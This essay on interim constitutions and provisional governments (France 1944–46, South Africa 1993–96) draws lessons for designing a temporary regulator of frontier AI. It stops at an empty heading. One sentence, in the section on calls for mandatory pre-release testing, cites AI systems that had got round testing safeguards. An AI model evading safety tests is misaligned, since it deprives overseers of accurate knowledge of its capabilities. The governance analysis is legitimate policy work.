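# Who writes the rules for AI in a transition period: lessons from provisional governments and constituent assemblies

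## Provisional governments, constituent assemblies and the missing rules for AI

A provisional government rules a state until institutions under a new constitution replace it. Such governments usually appear after a revolution, a war or a negotiated end to a dictatorship, when the old constitution has lost its force and nobody has yet written the next one. In the meantime, taxes still fall due, courts still need law to apply, and somebody has to decide who may vote in the first election. So someone must make rules before the permanent rule-maker exists. Whoever makes them can shape what follows, partly by deciding who takes part in writing the permanent rules, and partly because people get used to the temporary ones.

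There is some evidence that temporary arrangements last. In *Interim Constitutions*, a policy paper for the democracy-support organisation International IDEA, Zulueta-Fülscher (2015) listed 30 temporary constitutions that states had adopted since 1990. By 2015, 21 of them had given way to a later text. The later text rarely turned a republic into a monarchy, a unitary state into a federal one, or a presidential system into a parliamentary one. She concludes that interim arrangements are more likely than not to survive. That doesn't quite prove that the interim text caused the outcome, because the parties that struck the first bargain were often still powerful when the second was negotiated, and they might have chosen the same thing anyway. Seven of the countries did change the structure of their legislature, from one chamber to two.

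Governments now face a version of this problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A statute or treaty can take years to write, and the companies release new models in the meantime. A temporary body could make binding rules for that period. States have been setting up temporary rule-makers for more than two centuries, and the results can inform the design of one for AI.

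### The basic terms

Shain and Linz (1995), in *Provisional governments*, describe a new ruling elite that takes over after a revolution or coup and declares itself provisional, which signals that it intends to hold free elections soon. *Interim Governments* (2021), a practice brief from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), excludes from its definition any unelected government that does not promise ordinary elections within a reasonable time. Nepal's interim government, which came out of a 2006 peace deal and lasted until 2008, meets that requirement.

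A decree is a binding rule that an executive issues without a legislative vote. Some countries call it an ordinance or an order. From 1997 to 2003, for example, the rulers of the Democratic Republic of the Congo governed by decree after a seizure of power ended the transitional constitution of 1994.

A constituent assembly is a body chosen to write a constitution. The Federal Convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787, with 55 members, wrote the constitution of the United States and did little else. A constituent legislature both writes a constitution and passes ordinary laws, as the French assembly of 1789 did. It can be a sitting parliament that takes on the extra job or an assembly that starts with the constitution and then becomes a parliament. Even if everyone behaves well, the double role distracts from writing the constitution. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Clearing and Strengthening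 the Channels of Constitution Making*, contrasts the intense focus of Philadelphia with the French assembly, whose legislative and executive business constantly interrupted its work on the constitution.

An interim constitution governs a state while drafters prepare the permanent one, as Poland's "Small Constitution" did from 1992 to 1997. It is meant to be the supreme law for as long as it lasts. Zulueta-Fülscher distinguishes it on this basis from a peace agreement, whose force depends mostly on the continued consent of its signatories.

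Ratification is the approval of a draft by someone other than its drafters, such as voters, parliaments or states. Specially elected assemblies in the American states ratified the constitution drafted in Philadelphia. After ratification, a permanent regime, meaning law and institutions with no end date, replaces the interim authority. Later generations can still amend it.

### Three powers that one body may or may not hold

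An interim authority may have the power to govern by decree, draft the permanent text, or approve that text, and some have all three. It helps to distinguish these powers because their effects last for different lengths of time.

A decree takes effect at once. The next legislature can in principle repeal it, but repeal takes time and votes, and people will have made plans around the rule. IFIT therefore advises interim governments to be cautious about policies that unduly bind their successors, unless they have been specifically instructed to make them, because their mandate is limited and overstepping it can easily produce a backlash.

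A majority that drafts a constitution can keep influence after it loses power. Elster points out that constituent assemblies almost always adopt a constitution by simple majority, while the constitution itself usually requires a larger majority for amendments. Suppose 51 members of a 100-member assembly adopt a text that requires 67 votes to amend in a future parliament of 100. If the winning side later shrinks to 34 seats, it can still block every amendment. An ordinary law passed by the same 51 members could be repealed as soon as they lost their majority.

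Drafters who know that voters must approve a text have a reason to leave out what voters would reject, so a ratifier can influence the text without writing any of it. Scholars call this a downstream constraint. An upstream constraint comes from whoever set up the assembly, and it can be weak. *Constituent Assemblies*, by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, gives the example of the Philadelphia convention. The Continental Congress had instructed the convention to revise the Articles of Confederation, but it wrote a new constitution instead. It also took ratification away from the state legislatures, which stood to lose power under the new text and were unlikely to agree to it.

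A final vote on a constitution means little if the same people control every step before it. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) describes how Romania adopted a constitution in February 1938. A new cabinet took office on 12 February and announced that a commission would draft the text, which appeared on the 21st. A referendum followed on the 24th, under a state of siege, with voters declaring their choice aloud. Three days later the king promulgated the constitution, which began a short royal dictatorship. Voters had formally ratified it, but the crown and its ministers had controlled the process.

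Most cases are less stark, and there is no single normal arrangement. Ginsburg and colleagues gathered information on 460 national constitutions from 1789 to 2005. In just under half, only one type of actor was formally involved, most often a legislature (89 cases). Executives had some role in 51 per cent, though sometimes they only signed the text. In other processes, several bodies handled the text in turn. A commission with foreign advisers drafted Afghanistan's 2004 constitution in relative secrecy and sent it to the president's office. A large assembly, the Loya Jirga, then debated and adopted it. Ginsburg and colleagues suspect that the early actors in such a sequence have disproportionate influence, since later ones mostly react to an existing text.

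The cases of France, South Africa, Iraq and Bangladesh differ mainly in who held each power. In Iraq, for instance, an occupying authority issued decrees, an elected Iraqi assembly later worked on the permanent constitution, and voters ratified it.

### Institutional self-dealing

Drafters engage in institutional self-dealing when they give extra power to the institution they belong to or expect to join. Suppose a town takes over its harbour from a bankrupt company, appoints five commissioners to run it for a year and asks them to write the permanent harbour law. Their draft creates a harbour commission that sets its own fees, hears complaints against itself and gives its members ten-year terms. The five have taken no bribes, and after a hard year they may sincerely believe that only a strong commission can keep the port open. But they would probably have written a different law if another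 body were going to run the harbour, and the town cannot easily tell their expertise from their interest. Asking outsiders to draft the law helps only if they do not expect seats on the new commission.

Elster's *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009) finds the same difficulty where a legislature writes the constitution that will regulate it. How often drafters behave like the five commissioners is less clear. Ginsburg and colleagues found signs of this behavior where executives had led the process, but not where legislatures had. Schnelle's *Empirical Self-Dealing in Constitution-Making* uses 711 processes and reports a measurable effect, but does not claim to have shown its cause.

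### What an interim AI authority would be

An interim AI authority would be a temporary body whose rules bind developers while a legislature writes a statute or states negotiate a treaty. It might forbid companies from releasing models above some level of capability until outside testers had examined them, with the rule lasting until the statute took effect. The authority's rules would correspond to a provisional government's decrees, and the statute or treaty would correspond to the constitution. Ratification would be a parliamentary vote or, for a treaty, the consent of the states joining it.

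A revolutionary cabinet is only one form such a body can take. In their wider study of interim governments, Shain and Linz distinguish four types: governments led by the former opposition, power-sharing coalitions, caretaker governments led by the outgoing rulers, and administrations run by the United Nations. East Timor had a UN administration from 1999 to 2002. The broader term "interim authority" covers all of these, as well as temporary international bodies that govern no territory.

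As of December 2026, no body has binding power over all frontier AI. The European Union and China have binding rules, but only for AI in their own markets. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first binding international treaty on AI. Such a treaty puts duties on the states that join it, but it does not create a regulator that can give orders to developers. The United Nations has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and an independent scientific panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that all 193 member states met in Geneva for the forum's first session, where they had the panel's first report before them.

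The nearest equivalent in the United States is temporary but rests on voluntary commitments. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that a new federal task force had told AI companies to report incidents. The White House and leading AI companies also released a joint commitment that month, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary document pointing towards self-regulation. On 9 November, governments and companies also pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Such pledges can change what companies do, but no one can enforce them as they could a decree.

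Some governments want to go further and make testing mandatory before release. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led an appeal for this, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters the next day. By mid-October Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, put the number at more than 30 countries. The signatories also propose exploring, but not yet founding, a new international institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

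Komaitis doubts that a single institution is the right aim. He argues that governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies, and that the remedy is to build testing expertise in many countries and connect it, much as separate organisations came to look after different parts of the internet. This is a good argument for spreading expertise, but it leaves the question of authority mostly unanswered. Governments would still set the rules under his scheme, and each would have to decide who makes them until its permanent law is ready.

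Early choices may matter a good deal for AI too. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discussed a possible American regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. The article's premise was that design choices already being made would decide how well the regulator worked, even though it did not yet exist.

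### Six questions for every case

The cases are far apart in time and setting, so the same six questions go to each of them.

1. Who gave the mandate? Elections seldom produce an interim government. IFIT finds that bargains among political, military and civilian leaders usually do, which makes it important to ask who was missing from the talks. It cites Afghanistan in 2001–2002 as a case where leaving out major actors cost the arrangement stability or legitimacy.

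2. What limited the decrees? The limit may be a court, a list of permitted subjects, or a sunset clause, which ends a rule or a body on a set date unless someone renews it. IFIT wants the parties to fix the limits in advance, including the line between the interim government and any separate body that is writing the constitution.

3. Who drafted the permanent text, and what did the drafters stand to gain from it? IFIT suggests appointing some people to interim governments who agree not to hold political office afterwards. The same precaution could apply to drafters.

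4. What deadline applied, and what default rule? A default rule settles what happens automatically if the deadline passes without a permanent text; it might, for instance, dissolve the assembly and call new elections. Drafting a constitution took 16 months on average in the 148 cases that Ginsburg and colleagues could date, and half the cases took 10 months or less. Yet about a third of the interim constitutions in Zulueta-Fülscher's list set no deadline at all, and drafters in Chad, Libya, Nepal and elsewhere missed the one they had. Where no default rule exists, anyone who does well under the interim arrangement has a reason to stall.

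5. Who ratified the text, and what would a refusal have meant? When Ecuador's military government held a referendum in 1978, a "yes" supported the new draft and a "no" supported the constitution of 1945. Those voters knew what they would get either way. Voters who can only reject a draft, with nothing specified in its place, have a much weaker hand.

6. What became of the interim rules? Some expire on schedule, and some pass into the permanent law with or without anyone deciding that they should. Others simply stay in force because the permanent text never arrives. That had happened, as of September 2015, to nine of the 30 interim constitutions on Zulueta-Fülscher's list, the oldest of them a pair of Eritrean proclamations from 1992.

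## France 1944–1946: rule by ordinance and an assembly with a time limit

No elected national legislature sat in France from the summer of 1940 until the autumn of 1945. After the German victory in June 1940, parliament met in Vichy and voted, by 569 to 80, to let Marshal Philippe Pétain's government write a new constitution for the nation to ratify, but set no deadline. Pétain took over legislative power "until the formation of new assemblies", but never formed them or submitted a constitution for ratification. Lemaire concludes in the law course *La Quatrième République* that Pétain broke the mandate parliament had given him.

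Charles de Gaulle, a general and junior minister who was in London when France surrendered, had a much weaker legal claim to govern, because no parliament had appointed him. Lemaire classes the bodies he set up as a de facto government, one with no basis in law that fills a vacancy until lawful institutions can return. In October 1940 he promised to answer for his acts to the representatives of the French people as soon as they could freely choose some. He kept that promise five years later by submitting to an elected assembly, whereas the ruler with the stronger legal claim broke his own promise to end the provisional period.

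### Ordinances, and the theory behind them

De Gaulle's movement set up a governing committee in Algiers in June 1943, and a year later the committee renamed itself the Provisional Government of the French Republic. It legislated by decrees called ordinances. *Journal officiel de la république française* (Direction des journaux officiels, 1996), a reprint of the official gazette from its fifteen months in Algiers, covers about 400 of them.

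A Provisional Consultative Assembly sat beside the government but could only give opinions. According to the French Sénat, it began in November 1943 with 103 members, chosen by resistance groups and exiled parliamentarians, and grew to 248 after the move to Paris. An index of its papers at the Assemblée nationale lists a government request for the assembly's opinion on part of the 1945 budget, on which an ordinary parliament would have had the final vote. Lemaire attributes this weakness to the lack of an election, which nobody could organise in a country still at war. The ministers answered to de Gaulle.

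Lemaire observes that, on paper, the early Free French institutions looked much like Vichy's, with one man at the top, very wide powers and no parliament. She cites the jurist Georges Burdeau, who called the later provisional institutions authoritarian in structure but democratic in spirit. The government did not always act in that democratic spirit. It published its ordinance of 21 April 1944 on the organisation of public powers a day after issuing it, but the Revue Politique et Parlementaire reports that the government kept an ordinance of 10 January 1944 secret because some of its provisions went well beyond traditional legality.

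In August 1944, as Allied armies were advancing through France, the Gouvernement provisoire de la République française set out its legal theory in the *Ordonnance du 9 août 1944 relative au rétablissement de la légalité républicaine* (1944), which declared that the Republic had never legally ceased to exist. It followed that every law or regulation issued on the French mainland since 16 June 1940 was void. On this view, de Gaulle had kept an existing state going from abroad rather than founding a new one, and his ordinances were the Republic's own law. Lemaire says bluntly that the theory got its force from the winners of the war, who claimed the right to settle the question. Their cut-off date even covered Pétain's appointment as prime minister, which had been entirely lawful.

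In practice the government could not cancel four years of law overnight, and the same ordinance required it to state expressly which acts were void. The ordinance immediately struck down some, including those that had created special courts, imposed forced labour for the enemy or discriminated against Jews. Vichy acts it did not list stayed provisionally in force until a later ordinance dealt with them. Lochak (2017), in *L'œuvre législative de Vichy, d'hier à aujourd'hui*, writes that people long spoke of Vichy purely as a break, a parenthesis that this ordinance had closed, but its terms were more cautious. Any interim authority that inherits a body of rules will probably have to sort through them in much the same way.

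Some of the government's own ordinances have lasted to this day. Article 17 of the April 1944 ordinance gave women the right to vote and stand for office on the same terms as men. Women then voted in the local elections of 1945 and in the national election that October. The ordinance changed who would choose the constitution's drafters, and it was nearly irreversible because women would help elect any later assembly. Article 4 of the *French Constitution 1946* (1946) wrote the rule into the constitution by defining electors as citizens of both sexes.

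Social security is a harder case. The government created the general system by an ordinance of 4 October 1945, seventeen days before the country elected an assembly that could have passed it as a law. Had the government followed IFIT's advice about not binding successors, it would have waited. But the main resistance council had already put a right to social security in its programme, and the elected assembly kept the system and voted to extend it in May 1946. The ordinance seems to have lasted because it carried out something the main parties already agreed on.

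### The referendum of 21 October 1945

There was no such agreement about the constitution. Chemins de mémoire's *The institutional challenges for Free France*, a French government history page, describes wartime drafts ranging from minor reforms of the old system to plans that made a national assembly the source of all power.

The government's position that the Republic had never ceased to exist complicated matters, because it arguably meant that the constitutional laws of 1875 were still in force and the country should elect the old Chamber of Deputies and Senate again. But those institutions had collapsed in 1940 and voted power to Pétain, and few people wanted them back. The government put the choice to the voters, who elected deputies and answered two questions on the same day, so they chose their representatives without knowing which kind of assembly those representatives would sit in.

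The first question was whether the assembly elected that day should be a constituent assembly. A "no" would have restored the system of 1875, with the new deputies as its lower house. The second question, which mattered only if the first passed, was whether to approve a short bill, printed on the back of the ballot, that set out how the country would be governed until a new constitution took effect. If voters had rejected the bill, the assembly would have been free to run both its own work and the country as it liked.

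The bill gave the assembly seven months to draft a constitution, which would then go to a referendum. If voters rejected the draft, or if the assembly produced none in time, the country would elect a new constituent assembly with the same powers and another seven months. While drafting, the assembly would also pass ordinary laws, elect the head of the government and hold the government to account.

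About 80 per cent of the electorate voted. Of the valid votes, 96.4 per cent were in favour on the first question and 66.5 per cent on the second. The Communist Party had campaigned against the second because it wanted a sovereign assembly. The bill became the constitutional law of 2 November 1945. Guglielmi, in *Débattre d'un... et écrire le... Préambule*, notes that the law had constitutional force and was to lapse as soon as a referendum adopted the new text.

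A week after the vote, the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a civil liberties organisation, complained in Les Cahiers des droits de l'homme's *Trois résolutions de la Ligue* (1945) that official pressure through radio, cinema and the press had given the referendum the character of a plebiscite. The objection has some weight, because although voters approved the limits on the assembly, de Gaulle's government had written the only set on offer. Still, a third of them voted no on the second question, which suggests that people could tell the two questions apart and felt able to refuse.

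### Two assemblies and two drafts

The Communists came first in the election, with about 26 per cent of the vote and 159 seats, according to Wikipedia's *1945 French legislative election*. Together with the Socialists they had an absolute majority, and both parties wanted a single-chamber parliament. The Popular Republican Movement (MRP), a new Christian democratic party, wanted two chambers, and de Gaulle wanted a presidential system.

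De Gaulle had no formal way to press for it. Guglielmi writes that the assembly shut the government out of the drafting, and that no minister could put the government's view in the debates or ask for a second reading. A committee of 42 did the drafting, with seats filled by the parties in proportion to their strength. Its members included twelve lawyers, ten journalists and four law professors, but no civil servant and nobody who ran a business. Critics complained above all that they were party men. De Gaulle resigned on 20 January 1946. The assembly elected its own president, the Socialist Félix Gouin, to replace him, and the committee carried on to the same deadline.

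As the deadline approached, the parties tried to compromise, mostly in private meetings in the office of the assembly's new president. The talks failed, and on 4 April the MRP's members left the committee. They included François de Menthon, the draft's general rapporteur, who had countersigned the August 1944 ordinance as justice commissioner. The assembly adopted the text on 19 April by 309 votes to 249, several weeks before the deadline.

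The draft gave nearly all power to one National Assembly, which would elect the president of the Republic and the head of the government. In practice, the government could not remove the assembly or its majority, because the conditions for dissolving it were almost impossible to meet. Opponents saw this as a dictatorship of the assembly in the revolutionary tradition, while supporters answered that the elected majority should rule.

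The arrangement looked much like the one its drafters already worked under, with a single chamber that chose and controlled the government. The Communists and Socialists, who together held a majority, favoured a single chamber anyway, so they would have had reason to write this text wherever their members expected to sit. The resemblance could still reflect drafters favouring their own institution or getting used to the provisional system.

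On 5 May 1946 voters rejected the first draft constitution, with 52.8 per cent against on a turnout of almost 80 per cent. Under the default rule, the country elected a second constituent assembly four weeks later. The MRP overtook the Communists as the largest party, and its leader, Georges Bidault, became head of the government. Lemaire writes that everyone was tired of provisional arrangements by then, and this assembly worked faster. It adopted a new draft at the end of September by 440 votes to 106.

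The new text kept the National Assembly dominant but added a second chamber, the Council of the Republic, which could delay laws and propose changes to them. The two chambers would elect the president together. Voters approved the text on 13 October with 53.2 per cent in favour. Wikipedia's *October 1946 French constitutional referendum* gives the turnout as 67.6 per cent.

The October constitution passed with 9.30 million votes, about 157,000 fewer than the May draft had received when it failed, because the "no" vote fell by 2.4 million. Only a little over a third of registered voters had supported it, and de Gaulle, who opposed the constitution, used this against it. Flags of the World quotes his summary that nine million had approved the text, eight million had rejected it and another eight million had ignored it.

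### What the deadline and the re-election rule did

If the first assembly could have stayed in office until one of its drafts passed, its majority would have lost little by the defeat in May. It could have kept passing ordinary laws and choosing the government while it prepared another version, and it would have had little reason to hurry. Under the French rule, the majority risked its seats if voters disliked its text, and lost them on a known date if it stalled.

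Under the rule, voters also knew what a "no" would lead to, as in the Ecuadorian referendum of 1978. A "no" on the first question in October 1945 would have brought back the constitutional laws of 1875. Rejecting the draft constitution in May 1946 meant electing a new assembly, which would have another seven months to work under the same interim constitution. Voters could reject the draft without fearing that the country would be left with no rules or that the drafters would stay in power indefinitely.

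The scheme had drawbacks, though. Members of the first assembly could stand for the second, and the same three parties dominated both, so the new election shifted the balance among the drafters more than it replaced them. Voters also faced another election and another referendum within six months, and many did not vote in the referendum. A second rejection would presumably have meant a third assembly, and nothing guaranteed that the cycle would end with a text people wanted.

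### Why the constitution lasted only until 1958

The Fourth Republic, which the October text created, went through more than twenty governments in twelve years. In May 1958, during the war over Algerian independence, a crowd seized the government building in Algiers, and army leaders there called for de Gaulle's return. Parliament invested him as head of government on 1 June. The record of the next day's debate (Assemblée nationale, 1958) shows a committee agreeing that he should have full powers to act by decree, provided that only his government received them. A new constitution followed that autumn.

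One explanation for the weak executive is the way the parties wrote the constitution. René Coty, a deputy who later became the Fourth Republic's last president, told the first assembly that the original flaw of its draft was strict party discipline, even on questions of no real political interest. The second assembly was just as short of time and again left the text to the parties. The drafters expected to sit in the National Assembly and wrote a text that kept it dominant, which a tired electorate approved. If this explanation is right, a longer deadline or drafters from outside the parties might have produced a stronger executive.

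The other view blames the party system that had to operate under the constitution. The drafters knew how unstable the Third Republic's cabinets had been and wrote rules to prevent this. A prime minister needed an absolute majority of the assembly to take office. Deputies could vote a government out only by an absolute majority, after waiting a full day. If two governments fell in this way within eighteen months, the cabinet could dissolve the assembly, though not during the assembly's first eighteen months. A law course from UNJF, a French online law school, treats these attempts to discipline parliament as a partial failure.

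Prime ministers often got round the rules by resigning when their coalitions broke up, without waiting for the formal vote that counted towards a dissolution, and governments dissolved the assembly only once in twelve years. Different drafters could hardly have changed the party divisions. No party came near a majority, and after 1947 the Communists on the left and de Gaulle's followers on the right opposed the regime itself, which left a narrow and quarrelsome centre to govern.

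The second view explains more of the instability, but the drafters still bear some responsibility. They made dissolution depend on a particular kind of defeat that coalitions could easily avoid, and their own parties then avoided it. It is harder to blame the seven-month limit, because the parties had a real disagreement over whether to have one chamber or two. They understood it well by January 1946, and more time would probably not have settled it.

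The 1946 constitution lasted twelve years, which CFJA's *Histoire constitutionnelle française* (2018) gives as the average life of a French constitution from 1789 to 1958. Without the 65 years of the 1875 laws, the average life of a regime falls to eight years and four months. De Gaulle's government drafted the next constitution, that of 1958, in a few months and without a constituent assembly, and voters approved it by a large majority. It has now lasted longer than any other in French history. But it also came with a new electoral system that made stable majorities easier to win, so its long life is weak evidence that executives write better constitutions than elected assemblies do.

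## South Africa 1993–1996: an interim constitution that bound the drafters

South Africa's interim constitution set the procedure for writing the permanent one and limited what it could contain. A court checked the final text against those limits before it took effect. The French assemblies of 1945–46 had worked under a short law on procedure and could write whatever constitution they liked.

South Africa had long reserved almost all political power for its white minority. The National Party (NP) came to power in 1948 and introduced apartheid, a system that assigned rights by race. In February 1990 the NP government announced it would negotiate with the liberation movements, the largest of which was the African National Congress (ANC).

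### Why there were two stages

The talks nearly collapsed over who would write the new constitution. As the Constitutional Court later described it, the government and other minority groups were ready to give up power but wanted to help write the constitution first, because they feared an elected assembly would ignore them. The liberation movements answered that only elected representatives could write it, and that nobody in the talks, themselves included, had a mandate from the electorate.

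Both sides had reasonable concerns. The NP would have only promises to rely on if it handed over power before a constitution was agreed. But if the negotiators wrote the final text themselves, the new democracy would begin with a constitution that no elected body had approved.

In November 1993 the negotiators agreed on two stages. They would write an interim constitution and a list of principles. Voters would then elect a parliament to write the permanent constitution within those principles, and an independent court would decide whether the text complied with them. The outgoing parliament passed the interim constitution into law. According to South African History Online's *Certification of the final constitution*, the ANC had itself proposed the principles in its Harare Declaration, and they mattered as much to the ANC as to the minority parties, so they weren't simply a concession to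 the NP.

### The interim constitution and its 34 principles

The interim constitution took effect on 27 April 1994, the day of the country's first democratic election. Unlike de Gaulle's government before October 1945, the new government had no general power to legislate by ordinance. An elected parliament passed the laws, and the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (1993) bound both parliament and the executive to a bill of rights. It also entitled any minority party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a share of the cabinet posts, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president.

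Many of the 34 principles were broad. The permanent constitution had to be the supreme law, protect all "universally accepted fundamental rights", separate the powers of government and provide for regular elections, generally by proportional representation. Others were much more specific. One required that the provinces' powers not be "substantially less than or substantially inferior to" those in the interim constitution. Two more kept the coalition arrangements in place until 30 April 1999 and ruled out a national election before then, unless parliament brought down the cabinet.

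Nobody could amend the principles or the requirement that a court certify the text, not even the elected assembly by a unanimous vote.

### The deadline and the way out of a deadlock

The National Assembly and the 90-member Senate sat together as the Constitutional Assembly, so the same 490 people made ordinary laws and wrote the constitution. They had two years from the National Assembly's first sitting, on 9 May 1994, to pass the constitution by a two-thirds majority. The Constitutional Assembly's *Meeting of the Management Committee* (1996), a set of committee papers, puts that majority at 327 members. Provisions on the provinces also needed two-thirds of the Senate.

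If a draft won a majority but not two-thirds, the interim constitution laid down what would happen next:

1. The draft went to a panel of five constitutional experts who sat in no legislature and held no party office. They had 30 days to suggest amendments that might win over enough members.
2. If the experts agreed unanimously on a new version, the assembly voted on it, again by two-thirds.
3. If that failed, a simple majority of the assembly could send a draft to a referendum, once the Constitutional Court had certified it. It needed 60 per cent of the votes cast.
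4. If voters rejected the draft, or the assembly passed nothing in time, the president had to dissolve parliament and call an election. The new assembly had one year, and could adopt a constitution with 60 per cent of its members.

As in France, members who failed to produce a constitution would have to face the voters again. But the French rule gave the second assembly the same powers as the first, whereas the South African rule lowered the majority needed to adopt a constitution from two-thirds, or 327 votes, to 294. The ANC held 312 seats, so it needed other parties' votes in the first assembly but could have adopted a constitution alone in the second if the new election had gone much like the first. The smaller parties therefore had reason to settle while their votes were still needed. The ANC did too, since otherwise it would have had to risk an election and govern for another year without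 a permanent constitution.

Two-thirds of the assembly could amend the deadline, so it was less rigid than it looked. The ANC couldn't extend it alone, but the parties could have extended it by broad agreement.

They used this power instead to settle what would happen if the Court refused to certify a text, for which the negotiators had written no rule. In January 1996 the expert panel warned that the president might arguably have to dissolve parliament in that case, even if the assembly had met its deadline. The panel didn't think this was the better reading, but advised the assembly to remove the doubt. The assembly did so at the end of March, less than six weeks before the deadline. The South African government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act* (1996) gave the assembly three months to correct a text that the Court had refused, and one month after any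 further refusal. It also set time limits for the later steps of the deadlock procedure, which the original had mostly left open.

### How a sitting parliament finished on time

Elster argues from the French case of 1789 that an assembly has less time for the constitution if it also governs. South Africa's assembly did both and still adopted its text on 8 May 1996, the last permitted day. The Constitutional Court Trust's *The Constitutional Assembly (1994-1997)* records 421 votes in favour, or 86 per cent of the members. The ANC and the NP both voted yes. The Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP), whose base was in the province of KwaZulu-Natal, took no part, having walked out in February 1995 after demanding international mediation.

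Part of the explanation is that the members divided the work. A committee of 44 from the various parties did most of the negotiating, and a management committee ran the process day to day. Six other committees, each with its own experts, covered subjects such as the courts and fundamental rights. They had to handle some two million submissions from the public. The full assembly debated drafts that others had prepared, so parliament could carry on with much of its ordinary business.

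The principles also settled some large questions in advance, such as whether to have provinces and whether judges could enforce a bill of rights. This can't be the full explanation, though, because 67 issues were still open in early February 1996, including the death penalty, property, education, the appointment of judges and employers' right to lock out workers.

Most of the hard bargains came at the end. In April the negotiators held a private retreat, then agreed on the basic text in a 22-hour meeting. The parties proposed 298 amendments to the bill that followed. On 30 April the main trade union federation held a national strike over the lock-out clause. The parties agreed on education only on the night of 7 May, and the assembly voted the next day. This timing suggests that the deadline, and the consequences of missing it, did much to make the parties compromise. The committees made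 it possible to turn a late compromise into legal text overnight.

South African History Online describes the rushed last two weeks of drafting as extremely difficult, because each change to one part of the text affected others. The assembly finished on time, but its two years were longer than the 16-month average that Ginsburg and colleagues found, and nearly seven more months passed before the Court certified a text.

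### What the Court tested

The judges noted that no court had certified a constitution before. They invited objections from anyone, not only the parties in parliament, and heard nine days of argument in July 1996. Five political parties and 84 other groups and individuals objected, in submissions that ran to about 2,500 pages.

Many objectors had misunderstood the Court's task, which was only to decide whether the text complied with the 34 principles. The Court could not judge whether the assembly had chosen wisely, and complaints that the assembly had ignored submissions or met in secret were irrelevant. The new text did not have to resemble the interim constitution, except on provincial powers. Where a provision had two reasonable meanings and only one complied, the judges adopted that one and told future courts to follow it in all but the most compelling circumstances.

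The judges first asked whether the new constitution had the basic structure the principles called for. They found that it did, then went through the details. Once they certified the text, no court could reopen the question of whether it complied with the principles, even if the judges later realised they had made a mistake.

On 6 September the Court refused to certify the text. It stressed that the great majority of provisions complied but listed nine failures, although later accounts usually count eight.

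Some of the defects the judges found were narrow. The principles gave employers a right to bargain collectively, but the draft gave it only to employers' organisations, not individual employers. The chapter on local government did not properly set out how councils would be formed, pass laws and raise money. The draft also created a Public Service Commission to check political control of the civil service but did not define its powers, so the judges couldn't tell whether it would be independent.

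The text also barred any constitutional challenge to two ordinary laws, the Labour Relations Act and the law that established the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes. The judges reasoned that if the assembly could do this for two laws, it could do it for any number, and the constitution would no longer be supreme.

The rules for amending the constitution failed too. A principle required "special procedures involving special majorities". The text required a special majority, two-thirds of the National Assembly, but most amendments needed no vote in the second house, no notice period and no extra time for reflection. The bill of rights was as easy to amend as everything else, although the principles required it to be entrenched.

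Provincial powers were the hardest question, and the judges admitted that their answer was partly subjective. They compared the two constitutions power by power. The provinces had lost direct control over their police commissioners, and had smaller losses in education, local government and the pay of traditional leaders. The judges did not consider these losses substantial when weighed against the powers the provinces kept. But the new text also made it easier for national law to override provincial law. It let national standards prevail on the looser ground that they served the interests of the whole country, and in some disputes it presumed that the national law was justified. The judges found that this change and the other losses together reduced provincial powers substantially.

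Several of the failed provisions would have given more power to the national parliament, whose members had written them. They made the constitution easier for the National Assembly to amend, took powers from the provinces and protected two of parliament's own recent laws from the courts. This is consistent with institutional self-dealing, but a party that expected to win national elections for years might have wanted much the same even if its drafters had sat outside parliament. The protection of one of the two laws, the Labour Relations Act, has another likely explanation, because it also gave some protection to employers' right to lock out workers, which unions and businesses were fighting over at the time.

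### One failure in detail: dismissing the Public Protector

Principle XXIX required the constitution to provide for and safeguard the independence and impartiality of the Auditor-General, the Reserve Bank, the Public Service Commission and the Public Protector, an ombudsman who investigates misconduct in government.

The May text declared the Public Protector independent and set a seven-year term. Parliament could dismiss the Protector only for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence. A committee of the National Assembly first had to find one of these grounds, and then a majority of all the Assembly's members had to vote for dismissal.

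In an assembly of 400, that meant 201 votes. A governing party will often have that many. The Public Protector's work includes investigating matters that might embarrass the government, so a governing party under investigation could have dismissed the Public Protector with its own votes alone.

The judges accepted that the rule gave some protection. They thought members wouldn't take such a vote lightly, partly because a dismissal that looked wrong could cause a public outcry. But the principle required a safeguard as well as a declaration of independence, and they held that a simple majority was too weak a safeguard. The same protection for the Auditor-General, who checks how the government spends public money, failed for the same reason. The provisions on the Reserve Bank passed, even though they left the appointment and removal of its governor to ordinary law. The judges thought the bank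 needed less protection because its main job is to protect the currency, not to watch over the government.

The Court did not prescribe a remedy for the dismissal rule. Three days after the judgment, Wim Trengove, one of the Constitutional Assembly's lawyers, reviewed each failure in the assembly's *Certification Judgement Opinion* (1996) and suggested requiring a special majority for dismissal. The assembly adopted his suggestion. The final clause, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *State Institutions supporting Constitutional Democracy*, requires two-thirds of the National Assembly, or 267 votes out of 400. A governing party will usually need opposition support to reach that number.

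The two-thirds rule covers only the Public Protector and the Auditor-General. An ordinary majority of the National Assembly can still dismiss members of other watchdog commissions in the same chapter. Some objectors also complained about the independence of the Electoral Commission, but no principle required an independent body to run elections, so the Court could not refuse the text on that ground. This is a weakness of fixing principles in advance, because the Court could protect only what the negotiators had thought to list.

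### The second attempt

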